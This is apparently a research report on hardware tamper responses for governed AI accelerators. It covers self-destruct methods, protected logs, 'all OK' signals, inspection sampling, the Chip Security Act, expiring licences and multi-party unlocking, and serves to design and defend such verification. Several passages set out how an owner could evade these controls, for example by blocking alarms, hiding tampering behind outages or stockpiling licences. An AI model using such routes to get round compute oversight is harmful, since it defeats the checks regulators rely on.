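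Other ways of breaking silicon are slower. *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017), from the Saudi university KAUST, describes a polymer that swells to about seven times its volume when a heater warms it above 80 °C, cracking a thin silicon chip in under 10 seconds. The researchers also connected it to GPS, light and pressure sensors. Ten seconds is about a thousand times longer than the nanothermite took, and 80 °C is uncomfortably close to the temperatures at which accelerators work, though the researchers could change the activation temperature by using different materials.

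### What researchers have shown on accelerators

The 2024 flexHEG memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes of governed chips by the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated an accelerator that detects an intrusion and then permanently disables itself.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, describes the closest attempt. Licensed specialists used small commercial explosive charges on Nvidia P100s, an older data center GPU. The talk's summary concludes that the charges can destroy a GPU reliably, but its table shows that they destroyed the chip in only four of eight tests with different arrangements. They knocked the chip loose in one test, the chip survived in two, and one result was unclear. The arrangement that the talk recommends seems to rest on a single success. No tamper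 sensor set off any of the charges, and the talk leaves that integration to future work.

Other recent work covers parts of the problem. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton thesis (Forzani, 2026), presents a hardware switch that disables or throttles a GPU when an outside monitor sends an authenticated command, so it is an off-switch rather than a tamper response. TamperSec is developing secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a hiring notice by jonathan h on the LessWrong forum. These enclosures could provide the tamper detection for a system that disables the chip.

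*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips that destroy themselves when someone breaks the enclosure are one to five years away, and rates their feasibility as medium. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among proposed solutions, and proposes a monitoring scheme that doesn't require trusted processors.

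O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without help from chip designers could start by testing anti-tamper methods on FPGAs. This seems sensible for fuses, since Intel and Microchip already sell FPGAs that can disable themselves. FPGA tests would be less informative about excess voltage or reactive films, which depend heavily on the size, power supply and cooling of the real accelerator.

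### Fire, transport and accidental firing

Blowing fuses or deleting constants adds little danger for people nearby. Large charged capacitors can burn or shock a technician who opens the enclosure. Thermite is more dangerous because it contains its own oxygen and keeps burning when a fire suppression system removes the air. If each accelerator carried the 400 milligrams that Rossi and colleagues used, a data center with 100,000 accelerators would contain 40 kilograms of reactive material. Each accelerator would probably need more than 400 milligrams.

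Shipping explosive charges would be a problem even before installation. BSides Las Vegas lists permits, staff training, transport classification and disposal among the matters that any user would have to settle. The hope is for a sealed unit that people could handle and ship without a license, but nobody has built or certified one. A reactive film may be easier to certify than a detonator, though carriers would still want to know how it behaves when dropped.

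A loss of power could also trigger the mechanism by accident. The flexHEG memo suggests a circuit that uses electricity to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so that losing power sets it off. With this design, a flat battery would destroy the accelerator and start a small fire. The memo also suggests keeping the chips powered in transit, much as shippers keep refrigerated goods cold.

Temperature can mislead the sensors as well. Moore describes a circuit built by a team at Columbia University that detects a probe touching the wires between a processor and its memory. The first version raised false alarms when it was hot and missed real attacks when it was cold, until the team added a temperature sensor that adjusts the threshold. Their circuit responds by switching on protections such as encryption, so a false alarm only slows the system slightly. If the same circuit were wired to a fuse,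 each false alarm would permanently disable an accelerator. Requiring two sensors to agree before blowing the fuse would make accidents rarer, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one of them.

The table compares the methods. Few of these properties have published measurements on an accelerator, so most entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Speed and maturity | Retrofit | Stored energy | Fire and transport | Accidental firing | Evidence afterwards |
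|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blown fuses | Probably milliseconds; on sale in FPGAs | Only if the chip already has suitable fuses | Small | Little added risk | Chip lost, nobody hurt | Die and enclosure survive; logs can too |
| Antifuses across the die | No measurement; a proposal for accelerators | No | Small to moderate, at a raised voltage | Little added risk | Chip lost; design must tolerate a few stray activations | Die and enclosure survive; logs can too |
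| Deleted calibration constants | Probably milliseconds; a proposal | Perhaps, through firmware | Very small | Little added risk | Manufacturer can restore the chip if it kept the values | Nearly everything survives |
| Excess voltage | Works on small key circuits; no public accelerator test | Yes | Large, in capacitors | Shock and burns; batteries may complicate shipping | Chip lost; possible injury during maintenance | Enclosure survives; on-chip records may not |
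| Reactive film | Under 10 ms on a small chip; laboratory stage | Probably, as an add-on | Mostly chemical, plus a small capacitor | Fire; shipping restrictions likely | Chip lost; possible fire or injury | Little on the die survives; heat may also mark the enclosure |

### Apple's "Error 53"

A security feature can also mistake a repair for an attack. In a well-known case, some iPhones and iPads stopped working and displayed "Error 53" when their owners tried to update the software or restore the factory settings through a computer, according to the agreed facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Apple Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018). The court called the error a software fault, but Silicon Republic's *Australian court fines Apple A$9m over ‘Error 53’ controversy* links it to screens and home buttons that outside repairers had fixed, and reports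 that Apple described it as a security measure to protect the fingerprint sensor.

Fleishman (2018), in *Australia Fines Apple Millions for Refusing To Repair Bricked iPhones*, blames the failures on an update from late 2015, but according to the court record they began before February 2015. On February 19, 2016, Apple released an update that switched off the feature responsible and restored the devices. According to Silicon Republic, the update did not bring back the fingerprint sensor, and some customers said they had not recovered their photos and documents. Apple also offered a replacement, refund or reimbursement to all of the about 5,000 people affected in Australia. It did this after learning of an investigation by the ACCC, the country's consumer regulator, according to the ACCC's statement *iPhone and iPad misrepresentations cost Apple Inc $9 million in penalties*.

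On June 18, 2018, the court ordered Apple to pay a penalty of A$9 million for what it had told customers. Apple admitted leading at least 275 people to believe that it owed them no free remedy because someone else had repaired their device. The court declared that an outside repair does not, by itself, cancel a buyer's rights under Australian consumer law. It did not rule on whether disabling the phones was lawful.

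A maker of self-disabling accelerators could expect similar arguments over who pays when the mechanism fires after routine maintenance, but the comparison is limited. Error 53 was closer to a reversible software lock, which Apple could lift remotely because the phones could still load an update. No update would repair a melted die. The phones also failed at the next update or restore, possibly long after the repair, whereas a tamper response has to work within milliseconds. The people who had their screens fixed were not trying to get around any rule, but the owner of a governed chip may be. If that owner is a state, its dispute with the manufacturer would probably depend on a treaty or contract rather than consumer law.

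### Losing the evidence

If a tamper response destroys the guarantee processor along with the accelerator, it also destroys the record of earlier violations, and an owner who had run a forbidden training job would have a ready excuse for the missing logs. Inspectors would also want those logs when accelerators fail. If an owner blamed a cooling failure for forty dead accelerators, an inspector would check what the sensors measured, when the alarm went off, which firmware the chips were running and how much computing they had done. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough memory for months of logs.

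Sensors can show when someone breached the enclosure and perhaps where, but even with complete logs, investigators would need camera footage, door records and interviews with staff to find out who did it. They can use the time of the alarm to decide which hours of footage to watch. Without it, they may have to search everything recorded since the chip's last successful check.

The BSides talk notes that its charges mostly pulverized the die, "making any analysis difficult". This is useful against a thief, but it also prevents a verifier from learning whether someone had altered the circuits earlier or how the attacker got in. That information would be especially important if thousands of other chips shared the same design.

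Designers can reduce the loss by copying the logs to a separate memory, far from the mechanism that destroys the accelerator, or by regularly sending signed summaries outside the enclosure. They could also use antifuses to destroy the arithmetic circuits but leave the guarantee processor running to report what happened, much as a PolarFire chip can still provide its certificate of erasure. To sign that report, however, the processor would have to keep its attestation key a little longer, in a device that an intruder may already have opened.

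## Recording and reporting the intrusion

A chip that only records and reports an intrusion keeps computing, and people decide how to respond. The report can be a physical mark that an inspector finds, a log that someone reads later, or a message that the device sends at once. An owner who has broken into a chip will want to destroy or forge that evidence, so its usefulness depends on how much of it survives the attack.

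### Marks on the enclosure

A seal needs no power, clock or key, so an attacker cannot disable it by unplugging the device. An inspector checks the seal against a record from the day the enclosure was closed.

A seal can provide evidence of an intrusion only if the attacker cannot repair the seal or fit a convincing copy. A good seal therefore has a random feature that nobody can reproduce, such as the pattern of flecks in a clear coating, and the verifier keeps a photograph of it out of the owner's reach. The inspector also has to check that the chip behind the seal is the right one, because the owner could present an untouched chip in place of an opened one.

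Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock video cameras, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials, and note that data centers typically have such cameras already. But those cameras usually belong to the owner, so a verifier would want them to sign their footage or copy it elsewhere as they record.

A broken seal does not show when it was broken. If an inspector finds one in September and last visited in March, the intrusion could have happened at any time in between, so the verifier has to doubt everything the chip attested to in those six months.

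### A log that the intruder cannot rewrite

A log can show when the intrusion happened. The guarantee processor would record alarms, sensor readings, restarts and firmware changes, with the time of each. But an intruder may soon control the device, so the log has to remain trustworthy even if the intruder has all the device's current keys.

Cryptographers have a standard method for this. The device and the verifier start with the same secret key, K₁. The device uses K₁ to compute a tag for the first log entry, which is a short code that only someone with the key can produce. It then turns K₁ into K₂ with a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly reverse, and erases K₁. It repeats this for every entry:

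*tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, entryᵢ)*

*Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)*

Here MAC is the tagging function and H is the one-way function.

Suppose the device records a tamper alarm as entry 500, and the intruder reaches its memory just afterwards. The intruder finds K₅₀₁ and can write false entries from 501 onwards, but cannot derive K₅₀₀ from it and so cannot alter the alarm. Deleting the alarm would not help much, because the log would then end at entry 499, and continuing it would require K₅₀₀, which the device has erased. The verifier would notice when it asked for a new entry, unless the owner claimed that the chip had broken down at exactly that point.

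To trust this log, the verifier needs the stored entries and its own copy of K₁, but not the device's keys. A chip can therefore record the alarm, tag it and then erase every secret it holds. The verifier can still check the log even though the chip, without its attestation key, can no longer sign a report.

The chip has to finish recording the intrusion before the intruder reaches the key. A designer could have the chip first blow a single fuse, which leaves a crude but lasting record that something happened, and then add the details if there is time.

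Under a treaty, the verifier could also forge entries, because anyone who holds K₁ can create them as easily as check them. A state accused of tampering would certainly point this out. Digital signatures avoid the problem because the verifier needs only a public key, but they take more computation, and the device still has to keep replacing its signing keys and erasing the old ones.

### Live messages

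A live alarm reaches the verifier soonest, but it depends on the most things still working after the intrusion. The device must still have power, a transmitter, a route to the verifier and the key that signs the message, and it must not erase that key until it has signed the message. The message should include a counter or the time, so that nobody can pass off an old message as new.

The chip's owner usually runs the network, so blocking the alarm may be the easiest part of the attack. If someone disconnects the network cable before opening the enclosure, the verifier receives no alarm and has no reason to suspect tampering.

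Who receives the message also matters. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data center locations. This kind of tool could help a company that is worried about theft, but if the customer is the suspect, the message has to go to someone else.

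### The "all OK" signal

Petrie and Aarne describe a regular "all OK" signal, and someone investigates if it stops. This is meant to keep people from using an accelerator again after an attacker may have compromised it.

Requiring the chip to send a regular signal also works even if an attacker blocks the alarm. Smashing the transmitter, cutting the power or causing the chip to erase its key stops the signal, which prompts an investigation. To avoid an investigation, the attacker has to keep genuine signals coming from a chip that has detected an intrusion.

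The design has to make it difficult to fake the chip's signal that it is intact. Each signal should contain a fresh number from the verifier, as in any attestation challenge. The chip should sign only after checking its sensors, and if they detect tampering, it should erase the signing key before the attacker can copy it.

The signaling schedule determines how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. If chips signal every hour and the verifier acts after three missed signals, an intruder has at most about three hours before the verifier investigates.

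Chips also stop reporting for ordinary reasons. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, and each day 0.1% of them lose their connection for long enough to miss the deadline. The verifier would have about 100 chips to investigate every day, and two tampered ones would hardly stand out. Outages also come in clusters, since one damaged cable can disconnect a whole building. An owner could damage a cable deliberately to hide tampering.

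A protected log would resolve most of these cases. Each chip would keep recording during the outage, using a battery if the power had failed, and send its log when the connection returned. A chip with an unbroken record of normal sensor readings probably needs no visit. Inspectors could concentrate on chips that stay offline or have gaps in their logs.

The verifier can also immediately suspend its trust in a chip that stops responding and investigate later. Suspension causes the owner little disruption if the connection returns within the hour, and it limits what an attacker can do with a copied key.

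Some owners would refuse to let a sensitive data center send any data out. The verifier there would have to rely on logs, seals and however many chips its inspectors could examine.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can learn a lot from a random sample. Let *f* be the fraction of chips that the owner has tampered with and *k* the number that inspectors examine. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is untouched is 1 − *f*, and the chance that all *k* are untouched is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. Therefore:

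*chance of finding at least one tampered chip ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k*

If the owner has tampered with 1% of the chips and inspectors examine 300, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered chip (1 − 0.99^300).

The size of the data center barely affects this. A sample of 300 works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, and slightly better for small sites, because inspectors don't examine the same chip twice. The fraction of tampered chips matters far more, as these figures for a very large fleet show:

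| Fraction tampered with | Chance that 300 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Sampling therefore works well against an owner who needs thousands of altered chips for a forbidden training run, but poorly against someone who wants to extract model weights, since one chip may be enough.

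The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random. They have to pick the serial numbers themselves, from a list the owner cannot edit, and reach those chips before anyone can swap them. If the owner learns the selection a week ahead, the calculation is of little use.

It also assumes that inspectors have access to every chip. Tampered chips cannot be selected if they are in a hall that inspectors are not allowed to enter, or if the owner has reported them as lost or scrapped. A verifier could ask to see the remains of scrapped chips and treat an unusual number of losses as a warning.

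Finally, inspectors have to recognize tampering when they examine a tampered chip. If they do so with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*. With *f* = 1% and 300 inspections, the chance of finding at least one tampered chip falls from 95% to 78% if inspectors recognize half of the tampered chips they examine, and to 26% if they recognize a tenth. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each failure is independent. An owner who can open the enclosure without leaving a mark will use the same method on every chip they tamper with, so inspecting more chips won't help.

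### From a report to a penalty

After a tamper report, the verifier should first rule out network faults and scheduled maintenance, compare the chip's log with those of its neighbors, and ask the owner for an explanation. If doubts remain, inspectors visit, check the seal, secure the camera footage and perhaps take the chip to a laboratory. After the owner has had a chance to answer, someone with authority makes a finding and decides on a penalty. That might be a fine, the loss of a license to buy more chips or, between states, a response under the treaty.

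Every step can fail:

*chance of a penalty = chance of a report × chance that investigators confirm it × chance that a confirmed case leads to a penalty*

If, for example, tampering produces a report 95% of the time, investigators confirm 60% of those reports, and one in ten confirmed cases leads to a penalty, an owner who tampers has about a 6% chance of being penalized. Perfect sensors would leave that chance at about 6%, while penalizing half of the confirmed cases would raise it to nearly 29%.

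Reporting an intrusion changes little without a credible penalty, however good the hardware is. The penalty has to be large compared with what the owner gains, and it has to arrive in time. A company might happily pay a fine two years after a forbidden training run has made it the market leader. An overt adversary may not care about being reported.

### The Chip Security Act

Legislators have approached this through the Chip Security Act, a US bill against AI chip smuggling. Senator Cotton introduced it on May 8, 2025, and the House version, *Chip Security Act* (2025), followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a revised version on March 26, 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from the office of Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor.

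The May 2025 text of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) puts the duty to report on people rather than chips. Anyone licensed to export the chips would have to "promptly report" to the Commerce Department if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with, including by attempts to disable or falsify the location check. Commerce would have to impose this duty within 180 days. The duty is weak because exporters who never look for such information have nothing to report.

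The committee's March 2026 version partly fixes this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have one year, instead of 180 days, to issue a rule requiring a report whenever a chip's security mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip. A missing confirmation would then be reportable in itself, like a missed "all OK" signal. Evidence of tampering would also be reportable. The rule would allow "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism, which would cover ordinary outages, but Commerce would have to decide how long that is.

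The two texts also differ on audits. The 2025 bill does not mention them, although it lets Commerce verify a chip's location and ownership by any method it finds appropriate. The committee's text lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable security mechanisms. They are optional, since Commerce could choose another mechanism, such as location checks over the network. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner with enough warning could move incriminating items off-site. An inventory may also only count chips. An auditor who reads serial numbers and never examines the enclosures would satisfy the committee's wording but not the assumptions behind the sampling formula.

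The bill has moved away from disabling chips. The 2025 text would have directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, took this to include reduced performance or a kill switch. The 2025 text would also have obliged Commerce to require any further security mechanisms it judged appropriate. Rehman points out that the March text only allows Commerce to do so.

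In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The amendment drops the study of modifying illicitly acquired chips. It also weakens reporting, because the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, whereas the March text said that it "includes" one.

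As in the 2025 text, Commerce would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips at scale. The estimate would be valuable for designing governed chips in general, since Petrie and Aarne found the cost per device hard to estimate.

Any violation of the amendment would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which can bring civil or criminal penalties. However, Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not reveal tampering by an American AI developer at home.

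Enforcement might be modest. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the committee's version of the bill to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at the responsible bureau, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected "very few additional people and entities" to face penalties. Few penalties could mean that most exporters comply. But CBO expects the ten employees to write rules, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. It does not list inspecting chips among their tasks, so exporters or private auditors would presumably do most of the inspections.

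The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America, relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

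### Its status in December 2026

As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for their version of the defense bill, according to Newsroom America.

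On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills for the defense package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three export-control bills and needed only Scott's approval.

The resulting text, the U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Its bill number was still blank, so neither chamber had passed it in that form. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a summary by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of the bill's chip provisions. One caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to U.S. customers. The other requires the Commerce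 Department to refuse licenses to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. The summary does not mention the Chip Security Act. The agreement among congressional leaders makes that act's inclusion likely, but none of these accounts confirms that the final text contains it or its rule on reporting tampering.

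## Locking the chip until someone inspects it

A reversible lock stops a suspect chip from computing but leaves it intact for an inspector. Reporting alone leaves the chip running while people investigate, and permanent disablement destroys it before they can start. If the lock was triggered by an accident, such as a dropped crate, the owner loses some days of use. An intruder can't use the chip as long as the lock holds.

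A chip's response can also depend on which sensor is triggered and how severe the event is. IBM's 4769 does this with heat, and its thresholds for a temporary reset and for erasure are only a few degrees apart. A governed chip might only log a slightly high temperature, but lock itself when a track in its mesh breaks. An attacker may try to keep a serious intrusion below the threshold for a serious response. Designers could partly counter this by counting mild events and treating an unusual run of them as a severe one.

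### Thales' Luna module

The Luna PCIe HSM 7, a plug-in card already on sale, has a graduated tamper response. By default, it locks until its security officer, an administrator with a separate login, clears the alarm. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the card keeps its contents while locked and may need a reset as well as the officer's clearance. Until then, nobody else can log in, and the only commands that work are those for viewing the card's status or clearing the alarm.

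The lock is reversible because the card encrypts its contents in layers. According to Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*, an ordinary tamper event destroys the key to an extra outer layer, but the card normally recovers that key when it restarts. Decommissioning the card destroys a different key, which protects nearly everything stored on it. The card cannot recover this key, so the owner has to restore the contents from a backup.

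Two settings determine which of these happens and who has to approve the recovery. Policy 40 decommissions the card after a tamper event, and policy 48 requires someone to clear the alarm explicitly. The combinations work as follows:

| Policy 40 (delete contents) | Policy 48 (clear the alarm) | Effect of a tamper event | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | The default: the card halts and keeps its contents | The security officer clears the alarm |
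| On | On | The card halts and deletes its contents and user roles, including the security officer's | Someone clears the alarm without the officer's login, sets the card up again and restores a backup |
| On | Off | The card halts and deletes its contents | Someone restarts the card, sets it up again and restores a backup |
| Off | Off | The card issues a warning and its contents stay accessible | Someone restarts the card |

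Thales advises against switching both settings off. If both are on, the deletion removes the officer whose approval the card would otherwise need. That is sensible for an HSM, which has nothing left to protect by then. It would be a mistake in a governed chip, because the chip can still compute after the deletion and someone still has to decide whether the owner may use it.

The response also depends on which sensor is triggered. Mildly abnormal temperature or voltage triggers a logged warning that clears when conditions return to normal, while a larger deviation halts the card. Opening the chassis or removing the card halts it without a warning stage first.

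Thales responds most severely to battery loss. A low battery produces a warning, but an empty or missing one makes the card delete its contents even if policy 40 is off. Owners storing cards for long periods can prevent this with a third setting, policy 46, which disables decommissioning altogether. Thales' *Decommissioning the HSM Card* gives battery loss as the main reason to use policy 46, and says the battery then no longer limits the card's shelf life.

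The owner's security officer controls all these settings. Thales' *HSM Capabilities and Policies* marks policies 40 and 46 as "destructive", meaning that changing either one wipes data from the card, so nobody can weaken the protection and keep the secrets. Policy 48 lacks this safeguard. Even where it exists, the safeguard would do little for a governed chip, because the owner may be willing to lose the stored data to get an accelerator that ignores alarms.

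The card's usual status commands show only the latest tamper event, and seeing the full list takes a separate diagnostic tool. An inspector who relied on the usual commands might find an overheating alarm and miss that the chassis had been open an hour earlier.

### PolarFire's four responses

Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs leave even more to the customer. Separate wires inside the chip signal events such as a broken mesh, a clock glitch or a failed passcode, and the customer's own circuit decides what to do about them. It has four options:

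| Response | What it does | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Disable inputs and outputs | Cuts off the pins the customer selected in advance | The customer's circuit releases the signal |
| Lock down | Closes all the customer's security locks, so the chip ignores programming commands | The circuit releases the signal; passcodes stay locked |
| Reset | Powers the chip down and starts it again | The chip finishes its normal startup |
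| Zeroize | Erases the chip, in one of two modes | The chip is reprogrammable in one mode and unusable in the other |

The circuit can also ignore an alarm, and Microchip's *Device-Level Anti-Tamper Features* confirms that the customer's design then keeps running normally. The exceptions are a few internal faults that Microchip's *Tamper Detection Flags* classes as fatal. These force a restart after the design has had at least 10 microseconds to clean up.

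The milder options would be poor locks for an accelerator. A lockdown protects the chip against reprogramming, but the design already loaded presumably keeps running. Disabling the inputs and outputs would work better, since a chip that cannot communicate is of little use in a cluster. However, according to Microchip's *I/O Disable*, this leaves the transceivers connected, the high-speed links a cluster would depend on, so the designer has to shut them down separately.

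A more basic problem is that the first two responses last only while the customer's circuit keeps sending a signal, so an intruder can open the lock by disabling that circuit. A governed chip needs to stay locked until it receives something the intruder cannot produce.

### Licences that run out

An expiring operating licence is one way to lock a chip until someone inspects it. In January 2024, CNAS proposed that a hardened security module should stop a data center AI chip from operating if its licence has expired. A few months later, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described a simple version that a firmware update might add to existing chips.

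Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, all signed by the regulator. The chip handles it in this order:

1. At startup, or when its allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
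3. It records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Researchers call the mechanism offline licensing because it needs no network connection. The owner of an isolated data center could email the regulator a list of chips and load the licences it sends back.

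When a chip's licence expires, the chip can slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organization, in which the accelerator falls back to 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to an Intel product that lets customers pay to switch on features. At 1%, a chip could still run diagnostics for an inspector, and its owner could perhaps save unfinished work, but it would be nearly useless for large-scale training. A fleet of 100,000 such chips could do about as much arithmetic as 1,000 unrestricted ones, so a run that normally takes the fleet a month would take more than eight years.

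Licences could also apply only to large jobs. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) lists a licence requirement for computations in a certain size range as one possible rule. Under such a rule, a chip under suspicion could, for example, keep running a hospital's scheduling software but could not join a frontier training run.

### Turning a report into a lock

With licensing, the verifier can respond to a tamper report simply by withholding the next licence. The chip stops when it has used up its current allowance, without needing a shutdown command that its owner could block. An inspector then examines the chip, and if the alarm was false, the regulator issues licences again. The same procedure works when a chip stops reporting or is missing from its rack. Petrie suggests that a regulator who finds chips missing during a random inspection should stop licensing them.

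But the lock doesn't take effect immediately. A suspect chip can keep running for up to:

*time for the verifier to notice + unused allowance + any licences the owner has saved*

For example, if the verifier notices within three hours, but the chip has just started a seven-day licence and the owner has saved another, the chip can run for two more weeks. Petrie calls saving licences "stockpiling" and suggests that regulators require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

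Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but Petrie's design may limit how short they can be. The chip has to record every used licence in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Ordinary flash memory is too easy to alter, so Petrie suggests spare fuse bits, of which a chip might have only tens or hundreds. If a chip has 100 spare bits, uses one per licence and stays in service for five years, each licence has to last about 18 days, which is a long time to leave a possibly compromised accelerator running. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each startup and accept only a reply that the regulator has signed for that number. This removes the need for a record but requires an exchange with the regulator after every restart.

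A better solution is for the chip to discard its allowance when an alarm goes off. Petrie proposes something similar for a chip whose usage meters disagree, which may mean someone has interfered with one. The chip would then stop at once and need a new licence, which the verifier could refuse to issue until an inspector had visited. Any saved licences would also have to become invalid, or the owner could load the next one.

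Combining an automatic lock with a human inspection seems better than using either alone. The sensor can stop the chip without waiting for a person, and an inspector then decides whether it starts again. This also makes a highly sensitive sensor more acceptable, because a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than the loss of the chip.

### Will the lock survive the intruder?

Withholding licences stops a chip only if the licence check still works after someone has broken in. Petrie acknowledges that attackers may be able to defeat the check by disabling the part of the firmware design that halts the chip, or by tampering with the wires that carry the chip's usage readings. The design's main defence is that physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

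Another disadvantage of locking, compared with permanent disablement, is that a failed attempt to bypass the lock may leave the attacker with an intact chip to try again on. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working and failures do no damage. After 60 attempts on a chip, the attacker has about a 95% chance of success (1 − 0.95^60). A state with 100,000 locked accelerators could end up with about 95,000 working ones, compared with about 5,000 if each failure destroyed the chip.

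*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's more ambitious 2025 design, tries to solve this by putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation nearby, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own allowance. To renew it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the operation it controls, and the chip's results become useless.

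An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie places the security circuits next to the circuits they control, so editing one risks breaking the other. Failed attempts would then ruin chips. Detectors could also lock a block by resetting its allowance when someone tries to disrupt its electronics.

This design avoids two problems with other tamper responses. Every allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, so unplugging the chip locks it without the need for a battery. In the main version, the lock also stores only a public key, which anyone may read, so it has no secret that must be erased before an intruder can steal it. Other keys in the device, such as its attestation key, would still need protection.

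Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking at least 10,000 chips. It is less certain to stop a state that attacks openly, which may have helped to make the chips or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

All of this is still a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, lists embedded off-switches under "requires R&D", its category for mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Manufacturers would have to build the blocks into new chips, and a flaw in the blocks could stop honest owners from using their chips. Each renewal would also send roughly 10 kilobytes out of the data center, which Petrie concedes may worry owners who isolate their networks to prevent leaks.

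### Who may unlock it

A Luna card's owner can have its own staff unlock it, but someone other than the owner must decide whether to unlock a governed chip, and that party can keep expensive hardware idle. Petrie thinks the chipmaker should probably not decide, because it has a conflict of interest and might approve doubtful licences to avoid bad publicity. The chipmaker could still distribute licences that a regulator has approved.

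*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give the decision to an authority such as a national regulator or treaty body, which could refuse renewal because of current risk levels, an owner's legal status or a failure to follow safety protocols. Once chips depend on renewals, the authorizer can stop one that nobody has tampered with, and owners have to trust that it won't. Many states would object to that on principle.

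Requiring several signatures spreads this power. Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. HSM owners can do something similar on Luna cards that use physical login keys, by splitting a role's secret among several people. But the rule works differently for locking than for unlocking. If a licence needs *m* signatures from *n* parties, then:

*parties needed to unlock = m*

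*parties needed to keep a chip locked = n − m + 1*

When two of three parties must sign to unlock a chip, it stays locked only if two refuse. If all three must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring unanimity in a treaty between rivals would therefore let each of them shut down the others' data centers, even though it sounds like the cautious choice.

Requiring every signatory to approve a renewal also makes delays more likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of five signatories independently misses a deadline 1% of the time. About 5% of renewals will be late if all five must sign, but only about one in 100,000 if three are enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists dealing with unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of shared control, along with managing the keys and choosing who holds them.

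Under a majority rule such as two of three, a signatory state that tampered with its chips could unlock them with the help of one ally. The treaty could exclude states from decisions about their own chips, but unless the chips enforced that exclusion when checking signatures, it would depend on the good faith of the other signatories.

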